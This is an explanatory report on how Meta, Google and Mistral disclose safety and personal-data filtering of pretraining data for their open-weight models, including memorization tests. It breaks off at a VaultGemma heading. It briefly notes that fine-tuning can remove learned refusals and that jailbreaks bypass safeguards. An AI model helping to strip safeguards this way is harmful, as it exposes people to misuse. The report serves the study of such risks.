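# What Meta, Google and Mistral disclose about safety filtering of pretraining data in their open-weight models

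## How pretraining data is filtered and where companies report it

A large language model generates text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. Its weights, also called parameters, are billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the model has learned. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Many developers instead keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Meta (with its Llama and Muse models), Google (Gemma) and the French company Mistral all release open-weight models.

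Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the larger, the model learns to predict text or other data from a very large collection, most of it from the web. Developers measure the collection in tokens, which are words or fragments of words; Meta used more than 15 trillion for Llama 3. The result is a base model, which can continue a passage but hasn't been trained to follow instructions or turn requests down. Post-training teaches it to do both. Some developers publish the model at both stages, as Meta did with the models described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024), the largest of which has 405 billion parameters. "Base model" has a different meaning on the download page for Meta's *Muse Glimmer*, a smaller model from August 2026, where it refers to the full-precision weights, as opposed to the compressed copies for laptops.

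Data collected from the web will contain pornography, home addresses, images of child abuse and technical material useful for building a weapon, unless the developer removes it. A pretraining filter is any rule, list of sites or program used to remove material from the data before the model trains on it.

### The filtering pipeline

Filtering starts from a crawl, in which a program follows links and saves the pages it finds. The January 2026 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use, held around 398 tebibytes of uncompressed content. Developers discard most crawled material for reasons unrelated to safety. C4, an English dataset made from Common Crawl, shrank from 6.2 tebibytes to about 0.8 after cleaning. Almost every developer can therefore truthfully write that it filters its data, so it is more useful to know what the filters look for.

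Site blocklists require the least computation of any filter because the program checks only a page's address. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) describes them as an efficient first safeguard, which developers also use against sites likely to hold personal data. However, blocklists remove every page of a listed site, including harmless ones, and miss harmful pages on unlisted sites.

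The next step is text extraction. A saved web page is mostly code, menus and advertising, so a parser has to find the passage a person would read. Later filters process only the text the parser keeps. The developers of InternLM2, a Chinese open-weight model, used an open-source tool called Trafilatura for extraction, according to the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024).

Developers then apply hand-written rules. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) groups these by what they examine: a page's language, a computed measure of its quality, statistics of the text such as its punctuation, or particular keywords. Only the keyword rules bear directly on harm, and they are crude, since a list of sexual terms will catch a leaflet on contraception as well as a pornographic story. According to the 2025 survey, blocklists and keywords can accidentally exclude a large amount of data, and carefully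 designed rules are a compromise between safety and keeping enough text.

A classifier is a program trained on labelled examples to score documents for some property. The developer sets a threshold and removes every document on the wrong side of it. Quality and safety classifiers are easy to confuse in a technical paper. A quality classifier estimates whether a text is informative and well written, and Meta used Llama 2 in this way to help filter out poor text for Llama 3. A safety classifier estimates whether a text is toxic, sexual or otherwise harmful. A clear, accurate article on the synthesis of a nerve agent would score well for quality, so a developer who reports only quality filtering has not disclosed whether it filtered out dangerous knowledge.

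De-duplication removes repeated data at several levels, from whole datasets down to single sentences. Its main purpose is to improve training, but it also affects privacy. Models are more likely to memorize text and reproduce it word for word if it appears many times in their training data. *A Survey of Large Language Models* cites research that traces some privacy attacks to duplicated personal data.

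Developers de-duplicate and filter their data in different orders. For Llama 3, Grattafiori and colleagues removed duplicate URLs, documents and lines before running the quality classifiers. The InternLM2 team also de-duplicated early, then filtered for safety and finally for quality. Early de-duplication avoids scoring the same page thousands of times. It also affects how published figures should be read, because removing 1% of documents before de-duplication is not the same as removing 1% afterward.

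### A worked example

Suppose a collection holds 1,000,000 documents, of which 1,000 are harmful. A classifier catches 90% of the harmful documents and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Deleting every flagged document removes 900 harmful documents and leaves 100. It also removes 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless documents, so about one in twelve of the 10,890 deleted documents is harmful.

Harmful documents are so rare that a filter can catch most of them and still delete more harmless documents than harmful ones. If harmless documents outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, even a small error rate on the harmless documents is enough to cause this. These errors are a problem for developers because they are concentrated in related subjects. A filter for dangerous biology will mostly make its mistakes on ordinary biology, which the developer wants the model to know.

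The balance between these drawbacks depends on the threshold. The middle row of the table below shows the case just described, and the other two rows show how the same classifier might perform at other thresholds. The rates are invented for illustration.

| Threshold | Harmful documents caught | Harmless documents flagged | Harmful removed | Harmful left | Harmless removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
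| Strict | 99% | 5% | 990 | 10 | 49,950 |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 900 | 100 | 9,990 |
| Lenient | 50% | 0.1% | 500 | 500 | 999 |

A developer using any of the three settings in the table could truthfully write "we filtered harmful content", even though the lenient setting leaves fifty times as many harmful documents as the strict one. This claim is informative only if the developer also reports the threshold, the two error rates and a definition of "harmful", since the error rates depend on how people labelled the test documents.

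The number of harmful documents left after filtering also depends on the size of the collection. If the average document is 1,000 tokens long, a collection of 15 trillion tokens holds about 15 billion documents. At the middle setting, and with the same share of harmful material, 1.5 million harmful documents would remain. Whether a model could learn enough from them to matter depends on the subject and on how much they repeat one another.

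### Why filtering matters more for open weights

After pretraining, a company that runs a model on its own servers can train it to refuse harmful requests, screen requests and answers with a second program, and close the accounts of people who misuse it. Once the weights are public, the company no longer controls the screening and has no accounts to close. In the model card for *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta "strongly" recommends that developers add their own guardrails, but a person with bad intentions will not add them.

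That leaves the refusals, which are part of the weights. But refusing is a learned behaviour, and anyone who holds the weights can undo it by training the model on examples in which it complies. This takes the same tools that honest developers use to adapt a model. When Meta opened the weights of its Muse Spark model in October 2026, the company's engineers announced in PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) that a public training library already supported it. The same post describes extra safety post-training, meant to make the model harder to misuse without outside guardrails. That should help against someone who uses the downloaded model unchanged, but much less against someone who retrains it.

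The same caution applies to published refusal rates. Mistral measured an average refusal rate of 96.6% on malicious cybersecurity requests for Mistral Large 4, the highest it found among open models. Such rates apply only to the model as released, not to copies that other people alter.

Pretraining filters are meant to limit what a model learns, rather than which requests it refuses. If a model never learned a procedure, removing its refusals does not bring the procedure out. A user can still train the missing material back in or paste it into a prompt, but must first find it and recognize that it is the right material. If the filter removed the right documents, it therefore makes misuse harder even after the weights are released.

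Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from the larger Muse Spark, meaning it trained Muse Glimmer on Muse Spark's outputs. Muse Glimmer can acquire knowledge from Muse Spark this way, so a full account of what went into it would also have to cover the filtering of Muse Spark's data.

### Where companies report their filtering

Companies describe their filtering in four kinds of document. The most detailed is usually the technical paper. The researchers who built the model write it for other researchers. Publication is voluntary, and they choose what to include. An appendix to *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an openly documented training collection, lists what its authors could learn about other companies' data. For Llama 2, they found the size of the collection, 2 trillion tokens, but nothing about its sources except Meta's statement that it had avoided using its own users' data.

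A model card is shorter, and the developer publishes it with the weights, by custom rather than legal duty, for people who want to use the model. It covers the model's design, test results, intended uses and limits, but may include little about training data. In the Muse Glimmer card, Meta describes the data in one sentence, which lists public data, third-party data and information from Meta's own products, "curated and enriched" by vendors and staff. The full card, which the Hugging Face user arpecious reposted in *Optime 30B*, has a section on safety measures taken during training. There Meta lists curated examples of safe behaviour, reinforcement learning that penalizes policy violations, and synthetic data on handling private information, but does not mention a pretraining filter. Meta may still have used one, since a card is a summary and can leave things out.

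Risk reports cover the most severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. A company's safety staff write them, normally under the company's own framework, so the company also decides which models the framework covers. Meta placed Muse Glimmer outside its definition of "Frontier AI" because the model is generally weaker than Muse Spark. It still assessed Muse Glimmer "as a matter of prudence", and referred readers to the Muse Spark report for the methods. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, those posing systemic risks, to assess and mitigate the risks, but this duty does not by itself require them to publish the assessment.

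The training-content summary is the only document that providers must make public. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it trained on. The summary is meant to help copyright holders and people whose data a company has used exercise their rights, not to address weapons or abuse material. Providers fill in a standard form, issued in July 2025 with the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), and the rules have applied since 2 August 2025. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers Muse Spark, and the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists graded summaries for models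 including Google's Gemma 4 and Mistral's Ministral 3.

These documents differ in how firmly a company commits itself. "Filtering may include the removal of such pages" would be true even if the company had removed none, unlike "We removed pages from these sites."

### The releases

The table gives the main open-weight releases from the three companies. It leaves out many smaller and specialized models.

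| Developer | Model | Weights released |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 1 | February 2023 |
| Meta | Llama 2 | July 2023 |
| Meta | Llama 3 | April 2024; 405-billion-parameter version July 2024 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | April 2025 |
| Meta | Muse Glimmer | 10 August 2026 |
| Meta | Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 |
| Google | Gemma 1 | February 2024 |
| Google | Gemma 2 | June 2024 |
| Google | Gemma 3 | March 2025 |
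| Google | Gemma 4 | By August 2026 |
| Mistral | Mistral 7B | September 2023 |
| Mistral | Mistral 3 series, including Ministral 3 | December 2025 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 4 | 29 October 2026 |

All the Llama models, Mistral 7B and the first three generations of Gemma came out before the European duty to publish a summary began to apply. Their technical papers and model cards are the main record.

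Mistral first offered the trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4 as a preview in early October 2026. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mistral released the weights at the end of that month, after three more weeks of training.

Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 as the first of a new family of models, but did not release its weights at first (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark*). In August, it released Muse Glimmer and promised to open the weights of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2 (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). It did so on 15 October with Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) referred readers to a model card for the detailed safety results and described the full evaluation report as "available soon",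 although the weights were already available to download.

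## Harmful and adult content

Meta deliberately left toxic text in the training data for Llama 2. A year later, it described several filters against harmful and adult websites for Llama 3, but its descriptions of later models are much shorter. Google reports safety filtering for each of the first three Gemma generations but explains little about how it works. Mistral's papers on its first two open models do not mention safety filtering of training data.

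### Llama 2

In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) state in a figure caption that they "chose not to scrub toxic data from pretraining". They excluded certain sites that held a lot of personal information, but write that otherwise "no additional filtering was conducted on the datasets". They also report "more robust data cleaning" than for Llama 1, so the model did not train on raw web pages.

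The team wanted the base model to be useful for more tasks, such as hate speech classification, which requires a model to recognize abuse. They also wanted to avoid "accidental demographic erasure", which happens when a filter removes so much text about a group of people that the model learns little about them. Finally, they expected the chat version to need fewer examples during safety tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to handle harmful requests. They warned developers to deploy Llama 2 only after "significant safety tuning".

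The team then measured how much toxic text the data contained. They scored the English documents in a random 10% sample of the corpus with HateBERT, a language model adapted to abusive text. Their version was further trained on ToxiGen, a dataset of hateful and harmless statements about minority groups. The classifier estimated how likely each line was to be toxic, and each document's score was the average over its lines. About 0.2% of documents scored 0.5 or higher, which Touvron and colleagues call "a small amount of toxicity".

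At the 1,000 tokens per document assumed earlier, Llama 2's corpus holds about 2 billion documents, roughly 90% of them in English. If 0.2% of the English documents scored 0.5 or higher, that is about 3.6 million.

Averaging the line scores probably hides more toxic text. If four lines of a 20-line page are plainly hateful and score 0.95 each, and the other 16 score 0.05 each, the page averages 0.23 and counts as non-toxic. The method works best on documents that are hateful throughout, and could easily miss a few abusive comments below a long news article. Some of the documents it did flag may be harmless, such as a court report that quotes racist abuse.

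ToxiGen also covers only hostility toward groups of people, so the 0.2% is not an estimate of how much pornography or graphic violence the corpus contained.

Touvron and colleagues also used ToxiGen to test the base models' outputs for toxicity. The table gives the percentage of each model's outputs that an automatic measure classified as toxic.

| Parameters | Llama 1 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 23.00% | 21.25% |
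| 13 billion | 23.08% | 26.10% |
| 33 billion (Llama 1), 34 billion (Llama 2) | 22.57% | 21.19% |
| 65 billion (Llama 1), 70 billion (Llama 2) | 21.77% | 24.60% |

From Llama 1 to Llama 2, toxicity fell at two sizes and rose at the other two. Meta's researchers speculated that Llama 2 did no better than other models because they had "refrained from aggressively filtering the pretraining data". They also suggested that the larger corpus or the different mix of sources might explain the increases. The scores alone cannot separate these possible causes. Falcon, another open-weight family, scored 14.53% at 7 billion parameters and 23.44% at 40 billion, a wider gap than any between Llama 1 and Llama 2, even though both Falcon models came from the same developer.

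### Llama 3

Meta filtered harmful text out of the pretraining data for Llama 3. "The Llama 3 Herd of Models" (Grattafiori et al.) reports that safety work began in pretraining, mainly with data cleaning and filtering, and describes two filters for harmful web text.

The first removes whole websites. Meta excluded sites "likely to contain unsafe content", sites "ranked as harmful according to a variety of Meta safety standards", sites known to contain adult material, and sites with large amounts of personal data. A blocklist is enough for known adult sites, but the other criteria depend on Meta's internal judgements. Grattafiori and colleagues do not name the safety standards, say how harmful a site had to be to be removed, or explain how they identified sites likely to be unsafe.

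The second filter counted "dirty words" in the text to find adult sites missing from the lists, which go out of date as new sites appear and old ones change address. Meta took the method from C4, a cleaned English dataset that excludes any page containing even one word from a public list of obscenities. A count allows a more lenient rule, which could keep a news report that quotes one obscenity and remove a page with fifty. "The Llama 3 Herd of Models" gives neither the word list nor the count that triggered removal, so it is unclear how lenient Meta's rule was.

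These two filters would miss some harmful text, such as a racist essay without obscenities on a general blogging site that Meta had not blocked. The word count targets only adult sites, and Meta does not describe any classifier for detecting hateful or violent pages. It may have used one anyway, since it introduces the site filters with the words "among other mitigations".

Meta discloses less about how it filtered text in languages other than English. Multilingual text made up about 8% of the final training mix, and Meta's software sorted documents into 176 languages. As with English text, Meta removed sites likely to contain unsafe content, but Grattafiori and colleagues do not mention lists of obscene words in other languages. They describe language-specific rules only as a way to remove low-quality documents.

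"The Llama 3 Herd of Models" does not explain why Meta abandoned the Llama 2 policy on text. It comes closest to giving a reason when it discusses images. Meta trained experimental versions of Llama 3 to interpret pictures, using images paired with captions. An internal system removed pairs that Meta considered unsuitable, for example because of sexual or violent content. The researchers believed that having less of this material "improves the safety of the final model without impacting its helpfulness".

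This is hard to reconcile with the Llama 2 paper, in which Meta argued that leaving toxic text in would make the model more useful. Both positions could be right, since one concerns pictures and the other text. But neither paper compares two models that differ only in whether Meta removed the material, so both positions rest largely on the researchers' judgement and on earlier work.

A harmless picture can have a harmful caption. *Into the LAION's Den*, a study of hateful content in public collections of captioned images, found that filters that examined only the images left some hateful and aggressive captions in place, even when the filtering was conservative. The share of hateful content also rose by nearly 12% as the dataset grew. Grattafiori and colleagues report that they removed unsuitable images together with their captions, but do not say whether their system also examined the captions.

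For video, "The Llama 3 Herd of Models" describes filters for the language and quality of the accompanying text, excessive on-screen text, poor matches between text and footage, and too little motion. It does not mention a filter for sexual or violent footage.

They also do not report how much harmful text remained after filtering. Meta published a similar measurement for Llama 2, which had no such filters, but not for Llama 3. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how much difference the filters made.

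### Llama 4 and Muse Glimmer

Meta's launch post for Llama 4, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), describes the filtering in a single sentence: "we use data filtering in combination with other data mitigations to safeguard models". This makes clear that the filtering had a safety purpose, but Meta does not name any kind of content that it removed. The sentence also does not show whether Meta reused every filter from Llama 3 or kept only one.

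Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models reached a similar view in its *Meta Transparency Report*, which gives Llama 4 a score of 0 out of 1 for disclosing its data processing methods, 0 for their purposes and 0 for how Meta carried them out. The report records that Meta provided no information on any of the three. A partial answer on methods would also have scored 0, because a developer earns that point only by disclosing every method.

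Meta used none of its own users' data for Llama 2. For Llama 4, it included public posts from Facebook and Instagram, according to the copy of Meta's model card in Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*. A filter that removes whole websites cannot remove the hateful posts without also removing the harmless ones. Facebook and Instagram have rules against pornography and hate speech, so moderation may have removed much of this material before Meta collected the posts. Meta does not say in the launch post whether it checked these users' posts again before training.

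Meta also has a general web page about its training data, *AI at Meta: Transparency about our training data*, which covers both its openly released models and its own products. Meta says there that it "applies extensive cleaning, processing and modification" to its datasets, but only that these efforts "may include" removing duplicates and low-quality content and "applying privacy and safety safeguards". It adds that labels on its data "might" indicate safety, among other things. These statements do not establish that Meta removed harmful text from the data for any particular model.

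Meta's model card for Muse Glimmer has even less on the subject. It describes the data in one sentence, and the only phrase that could refer to filtering is "curated and enriched by external vendor networks and Meta personnel". This could include removing pornography or hate speech, but it could equally mean that vendors selected well-written text and added labels to it.

Meta's safety statements in the card concern the model's behaviour. It defines "content safety" as refusing harmful requests and responding appropriately to borderline ones. The safety measures it lists under training are the post-training ones described earlier, and the copy of the card published by Unsloth, a company that adapts open models, repeats them unchanged. NVIDIA (2026), which offers Muse Glimmer through its own service, wrote a separate card with fixed headings for training data. It entered "Undisclosed" for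 text data size, image data size, collection method and labelling method. These entries are more useful than missing headings because they confirm that the information was not public.

### Google's Gemma models

Google has used much the same sentence about harmful text since the first Gemma models. In the technical paper for the February 2024 release, it wrote that it filtered the pretraining data to "reduce the risk of unwanted or unsafe utterances", using both hand-written rules and classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content.

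Google's description is more informative than Meta's sentence on Llama 4, since it names two types of filter and states that Google applied them. It is less informative than the account of Llama 3. Google's researchers do not list the types of site they removed or define "harmful". They also mention harmful and low-quality content together, so a reader cannot tell which of the filters dealt with harm. "Unsafe utterances" are things a model writes, so the phrase describes the result Google wanted but does not specify which documents it removed to achieve it.

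The Gemma 2 paper, published a few months later, says that Google used the same filtering techniques as for Gemma 1. It repeats the aim of reducing unsafe utterances but omits the sentence about rules and classifiers, so readers have to go back to the first paper to learn what the techniques were.

The Gemma 3 paper of March 2025 repeats the aim, again in almost the same words, but drops the reference to Gemma 1. It describes one new step, which gives low-quality data less weight in training but does not address harm. Gemma 3 was the first main Gemma generation to accept images as well as text. Images need different filters, but the paper does not describe separate ones for sexual or violent images in that passage.

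Google's model cards for these generations add that Google filtered data for quality and safety in line with its policies, which are separate from the cards. However, a policy on what a model should not produce does not directly determine which web pages to delete. For example, a model that must not produce racist abuse may still need training data about the history of racism.

Google's wording stayed nearly the same while its models changed considerably. Readers can conclude from the papers only that Google did some safety filtering for each generation, not whether it improved its filters.

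### Mistral's models

The 2023 paper "Mistral 7B" does not describe the pretraining data or mention a filter for harmful content. It discusses safety only in the use of the finished model. Mistral's researchers recommend a standard instruction that tells the model to avoid harmful content, which they tested on 175 unsafe prompts. They also show how the model can be used for moderation by sorting prompts or answers into categories such as hateful or violent content.

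Mistral states on the base model's download page that the model has no moderation mechanisms. This warns developers that the model does not screen its output, but it does not indicate whether Mistral filtered the training data.

*Mixtral of Experts* describes Mixtral, a larger model that Mistral released in December 2023, and gives slightly more detail about data. It reports that Mistral used a larger share of multilingual text than for Mistral 7B and tested the model for social bias. It does not mention removing adult, violent or hateful text.

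Meta told developers that Llama 2's pretraining data contained toxic text, so they knew to expect it from the base model. Mistral hasn't said whether it made the same choice or filtered heavily. The refusal rates it has published for Mistral Large 4 don't settle this, because a model can learn to refuse in post-training regardless of what its pretraining data contained.

### Arguments for keeping and removing harmful text

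Some evidence supports Meta's point about hate speech detection. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a survey of filters meant to reduce harm, cites an experiment by Longpre and colleagues in which removing toxic text from pretraining data made models worse at classifying toxicity. A model trained on few slurs or coded insults has little basis for recognizing them. This matters because moderators use language models to find abuse. A developer could partly compensate by adding labelled examples of abuse in later training, but those examples would be far less varied than the abuse found on the web.

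Work by Dodge and colleagues on C4, cited in the same survey, also supports the concern about erasing groups of people. It linked C4's filtering to a reduction in terms for groups vulnerable to discrimination. This is probably because some words appear both in abuse or pornography and in ordinary writing by and about the people they describe.

Touvron and colleagues reported that about 6.7% of the documents in Llama 2's corpus contained a term for sexual orientation, and that 14.8% of those contained the word "gay". Multiplying the two gives about 1% of all documents, roughly five times the share that HateBERT flagged as toxic. Even if every toxic document contained the word, a filter that deleted all pages with it would remove at least four non-toxic documents for each toxic one.

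This objection applies to crude filters, but more careful ones are possible. *Towards Safer Pretraining*, a 2025 analysis of harmful content in web datasets, sorts harmful pages by intent. "Topical" pages discuss a harmful subject, as a news report on a hate crime does, while "toxic" pages are abusive or promote harm. The paper also introduces HarmFormer, a classifier for filtering harmful content. A developer who removed only the toxic pages could keep much of the text that explains what hate speech is and whom it affects. The model would still lose some ability to detect abuse, because moderation models also benefit from real examples of it.

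The methods Meta describes for Llama 3, site lists and word counts, can't make this distinction. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) presents profanity checks and web address filters as the common earlier approach and proposes scoring the text itself. The researchers had GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 8B rate documents on a five-level risk scale. They used 600,000 rated samples to adjust the filter to catch unsafe text without removing too much informative material. To score documents at pretraining scale, they used two methods and kept the higher score.

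Keeping the higher score means a document is removed if either method rates it unsafe. This catches more harmful text but also removes more harmless text. In the earlier worked example, the classifier's middle setting left 100 harmful documents and removed 9,990 harmless ones. Adding a second classifier with the same error rates and independent mistakes would leave only 10 harmful documents but remove about 19,880 harmless ones. Real classifiers often misclassify the same documents, so the second would usually catch fewer of the harmful documents the first missed.

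The main argument for removing harmful text from pretraining data is that models imitate the text they are trained on. The HarmFormer paper warns that training on unfiltered web data risks perpetuating toxic behaviour, spreading misinformation and amplifying social biases. For Llama 2, Meta chose to address this later, through safety tuning. The Llama 2 paper reports that models trained on less heavily filtered data needed fewer safety-tuning examples to become reasonably safe, but it gives no figures for this.

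Relying on later training is riskier with open weights, because users can undo it. *Deep Ignorance*, a paper from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, cites the many jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) as further evidence that such safeguards are fragile. People who start from the base model, as many researchers and companies do, also get no safety tuning unless they do their own.

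Filtering harmful and adult content from pretraining data offers less protection against deliberate misuse than filtering information about weapons might. Writing a racist insult takes no specialist knowledge, and someone determined to produce hate speech with a filtered model could train it on a modest collection of examples. Ordinary users are the most likely to benefit, because they would otherwise sometimes get abusive or sexual text they did not ask for. How often a model produces such text matters more to them than whether it can.

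Developers can also keep harmful text and change how the model learns from it. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* describes two methods: labelling toxic passages in the training data and adding demonstrations of safe behaviour. With labels, a model can learn to recognize abuse and associate it with a warning. Labelling preserves the examples that hate speech detection needs and avoids deleting pages about minority groups, but it still depends on a classifier to apply the labels correctly. Because the model still trains on the harmful text, a person with the weights may be able to draw on what it learned.

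## Personal data

Personal data is information that identifies a living person, such as a home address or a phone number. Meta, Google and Mistral all say they filter some of it out of their training data, but none lists the kinds it removes. Meta removes whole websites, Google removes "certain personal information" using automated methods it does not describe, and Mistral refers to "good practices". Meta and Google have published tests of how often their models repeat training text. Google also released VaultGemma, a small open-weight model whose training method limits how much it can learn from any one passage.

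### Dropping sites and masking details

A developer can drop every page from sites that hold a lot of personal data, such as phone directories. This misses personal data on other sites, such as a treasurer's mobile number in a club newsletter.

The alternative is to search within documents for text with a recognizable form, such as a phone number or an email address, and delete it or replace it with a placeholder. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) reports that the developers of OLMo 2, an open-weight model with public training data, masked personal information. Masking keeps the rest of the page, but a program is more likely to miss information with no fixed form, such as a medical history. A program that masks every phone number will also remove useful public ones, such as a poison helpline. *PrivacyMind* (2023), a paper on training models to protect private details, warns that masking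 can also lose information or make the text inconsistent.

Meta describes only removing whole sites. For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues excluded sites known to hold a lot of personal information "about private individuals", which suggests that a directory of politicians' offices could stay in. *Dolma* notes that Meta did not disclose which sites it excluded. For Llama 3, Grattafiori and colleagues removed sites with large amounts of personal data, in English and other languages, using the same filters that removed unsafe sites. They no longer limit the rule to private individuals. Neither paper mentions masking or gives the amount of personal data that led Meta to drop a site.

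Meta's card for Muse Glimmer, reproduced in Unsloth's *Muse-Glimmer-30B*, does not mention removing personal data. The privacy measures it describes concern the model's behaviour, such as sharing no more of a user's information than a task needs.

*Gemma* (2024), Google DeepMind's paper on its Gemma models, reports the use of "automated techniques to filter out certain personal information and other sensitive data". It does not say whether these techniques masked details or deleted whole documents. The word "certain" implies that some kinds of personal information stayed in, but the paper does not identify them. *Reading Between the Prompts* omits this qualifier when it summarizes the filtering for Gemma 2 as removing "personal information", which is a stronger claim than Google's.

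Google used the same methods for Gemma 2 and described its filtering for Gemma 3 in nearly the same sentence. The paragraph on pretraining filters in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) covers test questions, unsafe text and the risk of recitation, but not personal information. A later chapter on safety repeats the earlier reports' phrase about filtering personal information, but applies it to "the training data" in general. Google also filters personal information out of its post-training examples, so it is unclear from the report whether the pretraining filter for Gemma 3 was still in use. The reports on Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 also listed harmful disclosure of personal information, such as Social Security numbers, among the outputs that Google's policies aim to prevent. The equivalent list for Gemma 4 omits it.

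Mistral AI's *Privacy Policy*, which covers the whole company rather than a particular model, acknowledges that some personal data may remain in the public web data the company trains on, despite its "good practices" for filtering. The policy does not explain what these practices are. Mistral acknowledges the same about datasets it gets from third parties, according to *Third-Party Training Dataset Disclosure* on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. Mistral AI's help pages say that it does not disclose its training datasets, so outsiders cannot check them for remaining personal data.

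### How Google and Meta tested for memorization

Personal data left in the training collection does most harm if the model memorizes it, because anyone with the weights can then try to extract it. Google and Meta both test for this by giving a model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checking whether it continues with the original text. For the first Gemma models, Google's researchers proceeded as follows:

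1. They sampled 10,000 documents from each of the collections that made up the training data.
2. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each document as a prompt.
3. They compared the model's next 50 tokens with the next 50 in the document.
4. They counted an exact match if all 50 were the same, and an approximate match if the two texts were within a 10% edit distance. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other.

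Google first compared Gemma's memorization rates with those of PaLM and PaLM 2, two of its earlier models, on text it had also used to test them. Gemma's rates were much lower on this text because its training data had little overlap with theirs. Across Gemma's own training data, the rate was about the same as PaLM's. Counting approximate matches raised it by roughly 50%. Google published these rates only as charts.

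*Gemma 2* (2024) reports memorization rates below 0.1%, with more memorized text from code, wikis and scientific sources than from elsewhere. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) reports even lower rates, but gives the figures only in a chart. Approximate memorization was about 24 times as common as exact memorization in Gemma 3, so a test that counted only exact copies would have missed nearly all the memorized text.

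To test whether Llama 3 had memorized training data, Meta first indexed all the n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) in that data and how often each occurred. The researchers then drew prompts from both rare and common passages, varying the length, language and subject. They counted an output as memorized only if it included the original continuation word for word, and weighted the results by how common each type of passage was in the training data.

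| Model | English, n = 50 | All languages, n = 50 | All languages, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.20% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.26% | 0.24% | 1.11% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.47% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.60% | 0.55% | 3.56% |
| Llama 3 405B | 1.13% | 1.03% | 3.91% |

"The Llama 3 Herd of Models" calls these rates low and "roughly on par" with Llama 2, although the Llama 3 rates are almost 30% higher at both model sizes that can be compared. The text gives averages of 1.13% and 3.91% for the largest model, but the first is for English only and the second is for all languages.

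*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) also found that larger models memorize more, with a tenfold increase in size raising memorization by 19 percentage points. That study deliberately used a sample with many repeated passages, so its percentages are far higher than Meta's.

These figures do not show that Llama 3 405B memorizes ten times as much as Gemma 2, because Meta and Google sampled different data, chose prompts differently and averaged the results differently. Comparisons within each company's family of models are more reliable.

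Both tests also use prompts copied exactly from the training data. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) tested altered prompts, for example with doubled spaces or all capitals, and GPT-3 and PaLM still often continued with memorized text. Grattafiori and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts and looser matching might reveal more memorization. Outside researchers later found strong memorization of books in Llama 3 70B. *Memorization* (2025) describes their method.

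Meta's test does not report personal data separately, which is its larger gap for privacy. Its average of 1% combines phone numbers with text such as software licences and famous speeches. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) argues that researchers should measure personal data on its own because it is much more sensitive than most text.

### What Google found in the memorized text

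Google ran the memorized outputs through Google Cloud Sensitive Data Protection, a commercial tool that detects names, email addresses, account numbers and other personal details, and sorts them into three levels of severity. For Gemma 1, Google called the highest level "sensitive" and the other two "personal".

| Model | Highest severity | Lower severities |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | None | Some, with rates shown only in a chart |
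| Gemma 2 | None | 0.00026% of memorized data |
| Gemma 3 | None | None |

The tool matches patterns without considering context, so it would flag a company's public phone number just as it would a private one. Google therefore thinks the tool's results are probably overestimates. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports the same clean result for models that Google has not released as open weights.

The Gemma 2 figure is hard to interpret. The paper's wording implies that 0.00026% of memorized outputs, or about one in 385,000, contained personal data. If fewer than one prompt in a thousand produced memorized text, Google would have needed hundreds of millions of prompts to find a single case. Google may have meant a share of all outputs, in which case personal data would be more than a thousand times as common in the memorized text as the wording implies.

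Google's researchers write that the rate of personal data for Gemma 3 was "below our detection thresholds", which doesn't mean there was none. How low a rate a test can detect depends on the size of its sample. If Google used one million prompts, roughly the number in its later VaultGemma test, and three passages in every million led the model to reproduce personal data, the test would still find nothing about 5% of the time. The largest Gemma 3 model trained on 14 trillion tokens, or 140 billion passages of 100 tokens each, so three per million would be 420,000 passages. This is an upper limit, and the true number could be far lower.

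The test could also miss personal data that the model reveals. Google scanned only outputs that closely matched the training text. If a model gave someone's correct phone number but worded the rest of the sentence differently, the output would not count as memorized, so the tool would never examine it. The tool might also fail to flag a description of someone's illness and village, even if those details identified the person.

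A result of zero is still good evidence that the most direct method of extraction rarely works on Gemma 3. It is much weaker evidence about Google's filter, because the filter may have removed most personal data, or the data may have remained without the model memorizing it. Google could test which explanation is right by running the same tool on a sample of the filtered training data, but the Gemma 3 report does not include this test. The Gemma 4 report does not include a memorization test.

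### VaultGemma and differential privacy

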